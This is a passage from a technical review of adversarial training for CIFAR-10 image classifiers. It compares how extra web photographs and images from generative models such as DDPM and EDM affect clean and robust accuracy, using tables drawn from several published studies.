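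### How much clean accuracy came back

The table compares robust networks of the same size trained with and without the web images.

| Training method | Network | Clean, without → with | Robust, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 84.5% → 89.7% | 54.1% → 62.5% (PGD) |
| Plain adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 84.85% → 90.93% | 50.80% → 58.41% |
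| TRADES, Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 82.74% → 88.36% | 51.91% → 59.45% |
| Full recipe, Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |

Gowal and colleagues' full recipe combines TRADES with a smoother activation function and weight averaging, which tests the network using a running average of its weights from training. Without real unlabeled images, their WRN-70-16 had clean accuracy 9.49 points below the 94.78% of RobustBench's standard model. Adding the images reduced the gap to 3.68 points. The network was the same size in both runs, so its size cannot explain the change.

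The runs in each pair differ in more than the added images. For the WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule when they added the images. Their WRN-28-10 runs with web images used larger batches and processed twice as many images in total. Carmon and colleagues had to stop their run without web images early because it overfitted, while their run with web images showed no robust overfitting. These differences probably account for some of the gain, but the gain is similar across two research groups and two network sizes.

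Carmon and colleagues also repeated the self-training without any attack, and the web images raised the standard model's clean accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4%. For a WRN-28-10, the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training on the same images was 11.5 points without the web images and 6.7 with them. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy in every setting they tried. In a toy problem in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), robust self-training removed most of the gap to standard training.

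The 0.4-point figure may understate how much extra photographs could help a standard model, because pseudo-labels repeat the mistakes of the network that made them. Carmon and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, show the difference between true labels and pseudo-labels, since SVHN includes 531,000 extra images with known true labels. Those experiments used an attack budget of 4/255.

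| SVHN training images | Standard model, clean | Robust model, clean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled | 96.6% | 94.7% | 1.9 points |
| plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0.0 points |
| plus 531,000 with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 0.7 points |

With pseudo-labeled images, adversarial training no longer lowered clean accuracy, but partly because the standard model gained little from them. Replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels raised the standard model's accuracy by another 1.1 points and the robust model's by only 0.4. Robust accuracy under PGD was 86.0% with pseudo-labels, 86.4% with true labels, and 75.3% without the extra images.

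### The best models with real images

These are the main RobustBench entries that trained on real web images, with their cost against the 94.78% standard model.

| Model | Network | Clean | Robust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 5.09 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-28-10 | 89.48% | 62.76% | 5.30 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 3.68 |
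| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% | 2.55 |

Comparing the two WRN-28-10 rows, both trained with the web images, a better training recipe raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points but did not improve clean accuracy.

The 2021 model added 1.1 points of clean accuracy at the same network size. Carmon and colleagues had tried stronger data augmentation (altering training images to add variety) as an alternative to web images, but it recovered little of the gain. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* found that augmentation does raise robust accuracy considerably when combined with weight averaging. RobustBench's name for the 2021 model indicates that it used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another.

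The standard model in this table was not trained on the web images. The model that was trained on them has 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.17 points higher than the 2021 network.

### How many images, and which ones

Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with a different classifier and trained a WRN-28-10 on sets of three sizes.

| Web images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
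| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Clean accuracy levelled off at 200,000 images and robust accuracy at 500,000. Another 500,000 images improved neither, presumably because the classifier was less sure about them. Carmon and colleagues had expected this, since they thought Tiny Images held few relevant pictures beyond their 500,000.

The clean accuracy of the DeepMind group's 34-layer network fell from 85.85% with 200,000 web images to 78.34% with 500,000, below the 84.92% that TRADES reached with none. The group had collected images by search word and found about a million candidates for dogs but only some 50,000 for deer or frogs, so it had to repeat images in the smaller classes. It blamed irrelevant images for the drop, but that may not be the whole explanation. When Carmon and colleagues mixed completely random Tiny Images into their set, the benefit shrank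 to almost nothing without turning into harm. The DeepMind group also found that its networks underfit the larger sets, with low robust accuracy even on the training images.

The mix of CIFAR-10 and web images in each batch also matters. Gowal and colleagues found that three CIFAR-10 images for every seven web images worked best, giving about one point more robust accuracy than equal shares. At that ratio, each CIFAR-10 image still appears about four times as often as each web image.

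### Was it a fair test?

CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of Tiny Images, so the extra photographs came from the same search engines and were shrunk in the same way. Few real problems come with a parent collection like that. The match was still imperfect, because people had checked CIFAR-10's images and rejected line drawings, for example. In a DeepMind experiment with only 4,000 labeled images, 32,000 unlabeled images from CIFAR-10 gave 5.5 points more robust accuracy than 32,000 from Tiny Images. The Tiny Images still gave 16 points more than no unlabeled images. Unlabeled images would probably help on other tasks too, but less, depending on how relevant the available images are.

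A more damaging possibility is that the web images included copies of test images. Both groups looked for near-duplicates. Carmon and colleagues removed every image within a fixed distance of any test image, about 13.5 million images or 17% of the collection. Their threshold allowed a typical difference of about 36 out of 255 levels per pixel value, so it must also have removed many images that were only vaguely similar. The DeepMind group compared summaries of each image's overall layout and removed about a million images.

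In an early version of its experiments, the DeepMind group removed only exact copies, and robust accuracy was consistently 0.5 to 2 points higher than when near-duplicates were removed too. Near-duplicates can thus inflate results noticeably, but an effect of that size would explain only a small part of gains of seven points or more. Carmon and colleagues' procedure still had a minor leak, because they used CIFAR-10 test images to decide when to stop training the network that selected the pictures. This probably had little effect on the final accuracy.

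### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In mid-2020 Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman permanently withdrew Tiny Images, the collection they had created. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had reported that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs, with photographs of people filed under them. The labels had come automatically from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and nobody had screened them. The creators considered repairing the collection impractical because it was too large to inspect by hand and the pictures were often too small for a person to recognise. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

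The 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected were already in circulation, and Gowal and colleagues trained on them in work published that October. The most accurate robust models of the time therefore depended on data that its creators had asked people to delete. Anyone who respected the request had no comparable source of 32-by-32 photographs, and the collection had few useful images left. An image generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training set would avoid both problems if its images helped as much as real ones.

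## How can images generated from the same 50,000 photographs help?

In 2021 two research groups replaced the web photographs with images from generators trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Given enough of these images, adversarially trained networks became about as robust as networks of the same size trained with web photographs. Their clean accuracy rose too, but stayed about two points behind. The most useful images came from the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) that Ho, Jain and Abbeel published in 2020.

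### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. Each training example blends a photograph $x_0$ with an image of pure random noise, $z$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{s_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-s_t}\;z$$

The number $s_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first noise level to almost 0 at the last, so the blend ranges from a nearly clean photograph to nearly pure noise. The network receives the blend $x_t$ and the noise level $t$, and learns to predict $z$. A prediction $\hat z$ gives an estimate of the photograph underneath:

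$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-s_t}\;\hat z}{\sqrt{s_t}}$$

To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise at the last noise level. The network predicts the noise as it would for a noisy photograph, and the formula turns the prediction into a first guess at an image. This guess is blurry because many pictures could lie under that much noise, and the network predicts roughly their average. The sampler therefore moves only a small way towards the guess, adds a little fresh noise and predicts again. Over many steps the guess sharpens into one picture, which depends on the random numbers used.

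DDPM as published takes 1,000 steps to generate an image. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, 2021) cut this to 250 steps and still needed almost 24 hours on four graphics cards to make a million images of CIFAR-10's size. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator, are much faster because they produce an image in a single pass.

### The recipe

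The method is Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, with a generator in place of the Tiny Images collection. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* gives these steps:

1. Train an ordinary WRN-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 training set. This one classified 95.68% of the test images correctly.
2. Sample five million images from the generator.
3. Run the ordinary network on each image and use its top class as the pseudo-label.
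4. Keep the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class, one million in all.
5. Train the robust network with TRADES on batches of 1,024 images, with three CIFAR-10 images for every seven generated ones.

There are twenty times as many generated images as photographs, so at this ratio each photograph appears almost nine times as often as each generated image. The team chose the ratio that gave the best robust accuracy on held-out images.

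It is unclear how much the fourth step, the confidence filter, matters for DDPM. The filter raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the DDPM set and CIFAR-10 from 3.28 to 6.84. FID compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. Later in 2021, a second paper by much the same team (Gowal and colleagues) described a DDPM set without the filter. Yet both papers report exactly 85.97% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10. These are presumably the same network, in which case one of the descriptions is inaccurate.

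### Where could new information come from?

A generator's output depends only on its training images, its design and some random numbers, so it cannot produce a kind of frog that is missing from CIFAR-10 unless its design happens to supply it. A diffusion model that predicted the noise perfectly for its 50,000 training images would only reproduce them. New pictures appear because the network fits imperfectly and learns smoother regularities, which also cover pictures between and around the training images. The generator therefore adds assumptions about what images look like, and these turn out to be good.

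Adversarial training also makes poor use of the original photographs, as robust overfitting shows. A million varied generated images are much harder to memorise than 50,000 photographs, and their pseudo-labels give the model information that an ordinary classifier learned from those photographs.

An experiment by Sehwag and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on a million DDPM images and no photographs. With ordinary training, it reached 94.8% clean accuracy on the real test set, about the same as RobustBench's standard WRN-28-10. With adversarial training, it reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the 50,000 photographs. The generated images were therefore about as good as the photographs for ordinary training and clearly better for adversarial training, where the shortage of data is worse.

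### When generated images are good enough

The three conditions in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* assume a network of unlimited size. Gowal and colleagues also covered networks of limited size, for which it is enough that the pseudo-labels are right on every realistic image and the generated distribution matches the real one exactly. This is true almost by definition, since training on generated images is then the same as training on real ones.

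With no limit on network size, the generated distribution need not match the real one, as long as no generated image is a mislabeled adversarial example and every sort of realistic image can appear. A large enough network can then classify every generated image correctly under attack, including all the realistic ones. Unrealistic images use up capacity but do no other harm.

To test this, they treated images from BigGAN, a large GAN, as the real data. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurry random images and 1% BigGAN images, and tested them on new BigGAN images. As the 1% went from covering no classes to all ten, larger networks benefited far more. With all ten classes covered, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the ResNet-18. A larger network can therefore make up for poor images if some good ones are present.

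Gowal and colleagues made the blurry images with a very simple generator, a multivariate Gaussian distribution fitted separately to each class's 5,000 training photographs, and drew 100,000 images per class. Adding these images to CIFAR-10 raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%. The best mixture was 80% photographs, and any share between 50% and 90% helped.

The theory only partly explains this result. A Gaussian distribution gives every possible image some probability, so it technically meets the coverage condition, but the million images sampled from it are all blurs. The theory explains why blurs need not harm a very large network, but not why they help a WRN-28-10. The gain is also small. It was 0.93 points at the best of several shares, and ten repeated runs of the baseline varied by ±0.39 points.

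Pseudo-labels don't need to be very accurate. With a labeler that was only 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, and a WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%. With a labeler that was 95.68% accurate, the two models reached 60.73% and 63.58%.

### Coverage and diversity

Gowal and colleagues compared DDPM with BigGAN, StyleGAN2 (a newer GAN) and VDVAE. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into codes and to decode random codes into new images. The researchers measured two properties in the feature space that FID uses, taking 10,000 images each from the generator, the training set and the test set.

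The first measure is based on each generated image's nearest neighbour. With a perfect generator, a third of these neighbours would be training images, a third test images and a third other generated images. A high share of generated neighbours means the images are far from real ones or too similar to one another. The second measure, coverage, is the share of test images that are the nearest test image to at least one generated image. Real training images cover only 52.27% of the test set, so coverage can't get near 100% with samples of this size.

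| Images added to CIFAR-10 | FID | Neighbour is also generated | Test images covered | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 54.44% |
| Gaussian | 117.62 | 99.65% | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 49.10% | 60.73% |

Both measures rank the generators in the same order as robust accuracy does, while FID wrongly ranks StyleGAN2 first. A known weakness of FID is that a generator that memorised the training set would score almost perfectly. However, the comparison includes only five generators, and DDPM leads StyleGAN2 by less than one point on coverage but by 2.56 points on robust accuracy.

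Ordinary augmentation fails this test in the opposite way. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, produces images whose nearest neighbour is a training image 90% of the time and a test image only 4%. These images are varied but add little that the training set lacks.

Gowal and colleagues trained networks with shares of photographs in each batch ranging from 0% to 100% and measured their clean accuracy. VDVAE images gave no improvement at any share. At the best share for each generator, BigGAN images added 1.27 points, DDPM images 2.05 and StyleGAN2 images 3.45, although DDPM images were better than StyleGAN2 images for robustness. The DDPM network with the highest robust accuracy gained only 1.65 points of clean accuracy, so the best share for robustness differs slightly from the best share for clean accuracy.

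### Did the generators copy photographs?

If a generator had copied test images, the robust networks trained on its output would have had an unfair advantage. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reports that the creators of DDPM and VDVAE confirmed their models had trained only on the training set, so the models could not have copied test images directly. CIFAR-10's training set may itself contain near-duplicates of test images, which a generator could pass on. But the networks trained without generated images use the same training set, so this would explain little of the difference.

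Generated images that merely copied training images would be useless, though not unfair, and the evidence on whether the generators copy is mixed. In the neighbour test, 29.29% of DDPM images were closest to a training image and 29.17% to a test image, which suggests no copying. StyleGAN2's figures were 28.13% and 27.22%. Gowal and colleagues took this as a sign of slight memorisation, although a gap of 0.9 points among 10,000 images could easily be chance. When they repeated the test with a different set of features, called LPIPS, the DDPM figures were 31.20% and 26.39%. That gap is too large to be chance, so by this measure DDPM images do lie somewhat closer to the training photographs.

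The test would also miss most exact copies, since it used only 10,000 of the 50,000 training photographs. Still, heavy copying is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 result above, in which training on a million DDPM images alone produced a more robust network than training on the photographs did.

### Which generator's images transfer best?

Mixing generated images with photographs hides some of the difference between generators. Sehwag and colleagues avoided this by adversarially training a separate ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, DDPM and six GANs, and testing it on real CIFAR-10 images.

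| Training images | Robust accuracy | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 photographs | 48.7% | | |
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

DDPM was the only generator whose images beat the photographs. FID was a poor guide again: the generator with the worst FID came third.

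The last column is their own measure, ARC. They began with a theorem about a classifier's average robustness, the average distance from an image to the nearest point the classifier gets wrong. This average can differ between real and generated images by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the generated images of each class would have to move to reproduce the real distribution. The proof pairs each real image with a generated one. If a change of some size fools the classifier on the generated image, the same wrong point can be reached from the real image with a change no larger than that size plus the distance between the two images.

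Nobody can easily compute that distance from samples, so ARC approximates it. A discriminator, a network that tells generated images from real ones, separates the two kinds almost perfectly if nobody interferes. Even for DDPM a ResNet-18 was right 98.3% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues therefore trained discriminators against an attacker who may perturb both kinds of image, and recorded the best accuracy $A(\varepsilon)$ at each budget $\varepsilon$:

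$$\text{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \Big(A(\varepsilon) - \tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

ARC is small when tiny perturbations are enough to reduce the discriminator to guessing, and a small ARC is meant to show that the two distributions are close. For DDPM this happened at very small perturbation budgets. ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, but the theory behind it is weaker than that ranking suggests. ARC is at most a quarter of the Wasserstein distance, so a large ARC proves the distributions are far apart, but a small one doesn't prove they are close.

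The discriminators also give each generated image a score for how real it looks. Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM images into ten groups by this score, and training on the best group gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy than training on the worst. But choosing the best 10 million of 15 million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 points for a ResNet-18 and 0.3 for a WRN-34-10. Most DDPM images are evidently good enough that selection matters little.

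In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18s, with and without adversarial training, on between 2,000 and 10 million StyleGAN images. The gap in clean accuracy between the two kinds of training shrank as the number of images grew, and it almost disappeared when the task was only to tell cars from trucks. This is what Raghunathan and colleagues' limited-data account predicts. But the gap may still remain on photographs, because generated images can be much easier to classify. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, a WRN-28-10 trained on a million BigGAN images reached about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images and 43% on CIFAR-10.

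### What DDPM images achieved

The two papers from Gowal's team allow comparisons between networks of the same size. In the table, "CutMix" marks the runs that also used that augmentation, which pastes patches of one image onto another.

| Network | Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million DDPM | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million DDPM, CutMix | 87.33% | 60.73% |
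| WRN-28-10 | 100 million DDPM | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 web photographs | 89.42% | 63.05% |
| WRN-70-16 | none | 86.02% | 57.17% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million DDPM | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million DDPM, CutMix | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WRN-70-16 | 500,000 web photographs | 90.51% | 65.88% |

With 100 million DDPM images, both networks were very slightly more robust than their counterparts trained with web photographs, but their clean accuracy was lower, by 1.92 points for the WRN-28-10 and 1.77 for the WRN-70-16. The WRN-70-16 was 3.49 points less accurate on clean images than the best web-trained WRN-70-16, which used CutMix and reached 92.23%. It was 6.04 points below the standard model's 94.78%. In 2020, the best network trained without added images was 9.49 points below the standard model.

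Adding a million DDPM images raised the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 6.29 points but its clean accuracy by only 1.65. CutMix then added another 1.36 points of clean accuracy without changing robustness. CutMix therefore accounts for almost half of the clean-accuracy gain behind the 87.33% that RobustBench lists for a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images.

Generated images also made up for smaller network size. With 100 million of them, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, beating the 2020 WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters and reached 85.29% and 57.14%. Sehwag and colleagues found the same with 10 million DDPM images. Their WRN-34-10 reached 87.0% clean and 60.6% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 53.1% for TRADES without the images. StyleGAN images in the same set-up gave 86.0% and 52.5%, raising clean accuracy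 but not robustness.

### Why clean accuracy stayed behind

Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause. Sehwag and colleagues labeled DDPM images with three classifiers, each between 98.5% and 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10's test set, and found that the classifiers disagreed on up to 10% of the images. Some of the disputed images were so poor that a person would struggle to label them. Discarding doubtful images improved robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, but clean accuracy is more sensitive to labels, as the experiments with web images showed. The labeler test described above measured only robust accuracy, so it doesn't show whether wrong labels reduce clean accuracy. However, label noise cannot easily explain the gap to web photographs, because those had pseudo-labels too, and 5 to 10% of them were irrelevant.

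The web photographs showed animals and vehicles that are not in CIFAR-10, whereas a generator trained on CIFAR-10 images can only recombine what is in those images. This difference probably matters more for clean accuracy, which depends on recognising unusual examples, than for robustness, where even blurry images help a little.

The training method also accounts for some of the gap. Gowal's team chose the share of photographs to maximise robust accuracy, and a different loss can raise clean accuracy with the same number of generated images. The RobustBench entry for *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), a WRN-28-10 trained with a million synthetic images, reaches 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.28 points higher than that of the 87.33% network, and it is slightly more robust.

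Generated images can close this gap. A WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million images from EDM, a diffusion model from 2022, reached 92.44% clean accuracy, 3 points more than the same design had reached with web photographs.

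## Is it the number of generated images, their quality or longer training?

The WRN-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy trained on images from a better generator than the 2021 networks did, and it also trained for 2,400 epochs on a pool of 20 million generated images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports this network, along with experiments that vary the three factors separately. The results suggest that clean accuracy depends mostly on the first million images and on the quality of those images and their labels. Larger pools add little unless the network also trains for longer.

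The generator, EDM (short for "elucidating diffusion model"), needs only about 20 steps per image and has a better FID than DDPM (1.97 against 3.17 when neither model is given a class label). Like DDPM, EDM was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Their images look the same to the eye, so it was not obvious that EDM's better FID would matter for adversarial training.

### How the number of images affects accuracy

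Wang and colleagues fixed the length of an epoch at 50,000 images, of which 15,000 were photographs and 35,000 were generated, regardless of the size of the pool of generated images. A 400-epoch run therefore processed 20 million images, about 14 million of them generated. The table gives the results for a WRN-28-10 trained this way with TRADES at $\beta = 5$. The second column shows how many times, on average, the run could use each generated image, which is 14 million divided by the size of the pool.

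| Generated images | Uses per image | Clean, best | Clean, last epoch | Robust, best | Robust, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 84.55% | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 86.15% | 85.47% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 88.20% | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 89.71% | 89.48% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 90.76% | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 91.13% | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
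| 5 million | 2.8 | 91.15% | 90.93% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 91.25% | 91.18% | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 91.17% | 91.07% | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 91.24% | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points, and the next 49 million raised it by 0.1.

Robust overfitting disappeared over the same range. Without generated images, robustness peaked at epoch 91 and then fell by 9 points, while clean accuracy fell by 2. The peak came later as the pool grew, at epoch 171 with 50,000 images and epoch 365 with 200,000. With 500,000 or more, it came within the last few epochs, and any decline afterwards was negligible. The generated images evidently stopped the network from memorising the photographs, even though each one still went through the network 120 times in a run.

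A large number of generated images does not by itself prevent robust overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* compared million-image sets from three generators and reported that only the DDPM images prevented it. With BigGAN or VDVAE images, robustness still declined late in training.

### Why the curve flattens

Wang and colleagues argue that the plateau occurs because a WRN-28-10 has too little capacity to make use of so many images. They also saw accuracy on the training images fall as the pool grew, which fits a network that can no longer memorise its data.

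The difference between the two largest pools probably has a simpler explanation, which is chance. A run that uses 14 million generated images can include at most 70% of a 20-million pool and 28% of a 50-million pool, so the last two rows of the table are effectively the same experiment. Their results differ by 0.07 points in clean accuracy and 0.26 in robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues repeated the one-million run five times, the standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.12.

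This does not explain why the curve is already nearly flat between 1 and 10 million images, where a larger pool does mean fewer repeats. The curve is probably flat there because repeats do little harm at this stage. The trainer crops and flips images at random and computes a new attack every time, so the fourteenth appearance of an image still differs from the first, and the network can't memorise a million images in 14 passes.

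The step from 1 to 5 million images also changed how the images were chosen. Wang and colleagues selected the 1 million from a pool of 5 million, keeping the 20% in each class on which an ordinary classifier was most confident, but they used the larger pools unfiltered. The 0.7-point gain in robust accuracy at this step could come from either change.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, avoided this problem by drawing their one million at random from the same EDM images. They studied certified training, which uses networks whose output can change only by a bounded amount when the input changes slightly, so researchers can prove robustness instead of testing it. For the largest version of their best design, 600 epochs gave 76.62% clean accuracy without generated images and 81.24%, 81.42% and 81.20% with 1,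 5 and 10 million. Certified accuracy differed by at most 0.12 points across the three pools. The kind of network and the perturbation budget were different here, but again the pool size stopped mattering at about a million.

### Longer training

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for more than 400 epochs to test whether it could still improve. They used the pool of 20 million generated images, and each batch of 2,048 images contained one photograph for every four generated images.

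| Epochs | Uses per generated image | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 91.27% | 63.69% |
| 800 | 1.6 | 92.08% | 65.66% |
| 1,200 | 2.4 | 92.43% | 66.31% |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 92.51% | 67.14% |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 92.41% | 67.22% |
| 2,400 | 4.8 | 92.58% | 67.31% |

The same network on the same pool gained 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of robust accuracy when trained past 400 epochs, so its size was not the limit at that point. Size may be the limit later, because clean accuracy hardly changed after 1,200 epochs and the much larger WRN-70-16 did better with generated images from the same model. Image quality could also be holding clean accuracy at about 92.5%, and this experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

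Longer training helps only when there are enough images. Wang and colleagues found that without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered clean accuracy from 84.41% to 83.60% and robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, even though they kept the best epoch of each run. Altstidl and colleagues found the same pattern in certified training, where going from 200 to 600 epochs raised clean accuracy from 80.06% to 81.24% with a million generated images but lowered it from 77.21% to 76.62% with none.

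The two factors also interact in the other direction, as longer runs can use larger pools. Three of the WRN-28-10 runs lasted 1,600 epochs with batches of 2,048:

| Pool | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 92.16% | 66.34% |
| 20 million | 92.51% | 67.14% |
| 50 million | 92.27% | 67.17% |

Increasing the pool from 5 to 20 million images added 0.8 points of robust accuracy here, compared with 0.2 at 400 epochs. Increasing it to 50 million still added nothing, although a run of this length could have used every image in that pool. Gains from a larger pool seem to end once each image appears only about three times during training.

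Batch size complicates some of these comparisons, because Wang and colleagues usually used larger batches when they trained for longer. With 5 million images, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 1.6. The series with 20 million images avoids this problem because its batch size stayed the same.

The longest of these runs took almost six days, at 3.45 minutes per epoch for 2,400 epochs on four A100 graphics cards. The last 1,200 epochs mostly improved robustness, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.15 points.

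### Image quality

Diffusion models make worse images when they use fewer denoising steps, so Wang and colleagues could vary image quality without changing the generator. They generated a million images at each setting and trained a WRN-28-10 on each set for 400 epochs. They did this with both a class-conditional EDM, which takes the desired class as an input, and an unconditional one, which does not.

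| Sampling steps | FID, conditional | Clean | Robust | FID, unconditional | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% | 2.01 | 89.44% | 62.24% |

Even the five-step images, with an FID of 35.54, raised clean accuracy from 84.55% to 88.92%, which is two thirds of the gain from the best images. They gave less than 40% of the best images' gain in robust accuracy. Low-quality images therefore still help, but poor quality reduces the gain in robust accuracy by a larger share than the gain in clean accuracy.

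Wang and colleagues conclude that a lower FID leads to higher clean and robust accuracy. This holds for the large differences in the table, but the relationship is weak when FID is already low. Going from 10 to 20 steps lowered the conditional model's FID by a quarter but added only 0.16 points of clean accuracy, about one standard deviation of the repeated runs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.54 points, which is more than chance would explain. A generator with an even lower FID might therefore do little for clean accuracy, at least for a network of this size trained for 400 epochs.

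A second experiment changed only the sampling method. Wang and colleagues took an older diffusion model that others had already trained and generated images with its original sampler and then with EDM's, which follows the model's predictions more accurately. Each set took about the same computing time. With EDM's sampler, FID improved from 10.06 to 2.98, clean accuracy from 86.97% to 88.09% and robust accuracy from 60.53% to 61.46%.

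### Labels

FID cannot explain the gap between the two halves of the table above. The conditional model at 10 steps had a worse FID than the unconditional model at 20 steps (2.48 against 1.96), yet training on its images gave 1.2 points more clean accuracy. When both models used 20 steps, the conditional images gave 1.36 points more clean accuracy and 0.90 points more robust accuracy.

The most obvious difference is where the labels come from. A classifier with 96.15% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set labelled the unconditional images, while each conditional image has the class that the trainer requested. If EDM generates the requested class more reliably than the classifier labels unconditional images, the conditional set has fewer wrong labels. The results with web photographs are consistent with this, as wrong or missing pseudo-labels hurt clean accuracy there much more than robust accuracy.

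However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. In both sets, Wang and colleagues kept only the 20% or so of images in each class on which the classifier was most confident, which should already have removed many of the doubtful cases. The two models are also separate networks, and the conditional one may generate better or more varied images in ways that FID doesn't capture. A cleaner experiment would keep the conditional images and replace their labels with the classifier's.

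### From DDPM to EDM

The largest DDPM run in 2021 trained a WRN-28-10 on 100 million generated images for 2,000 epochs and reached 87.50% clean and 63.38% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues reached 91.12% and 63.35% with 1 million images and 400 epochs. The number of images and the length of training can't explain the higher clean accuracy, because the older run had more of both.

A closer comparison is between two WRN-28-10 runs with a million generated images, batches of 1,024, 800 epochs and three photographs for every seven generated images. The DDPM run in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reached 87.33% clean accuracy and Wang and colleagues' EDM run 91.43%, a gap of 4.1 points. Robust accuracy was 60.73% and 63.96%. Wang and colleagues describe their training procedure as almost the same, but several other things differed:

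| | DDPM run, 2021 | EDM run, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| FID of the generated images | 3.28, or 6.84 after filtering | 1.82 |
| Labels of generated images | assigned by a classifier | the class requested from EDM |
| Augmentation | CutMix | random crops and flips |
| Label smoothing | none reported | 0.1 |
| Learning rate at the start | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attack during training | 10 steps with the Adam optimiser | 10 steps of 2/255 |

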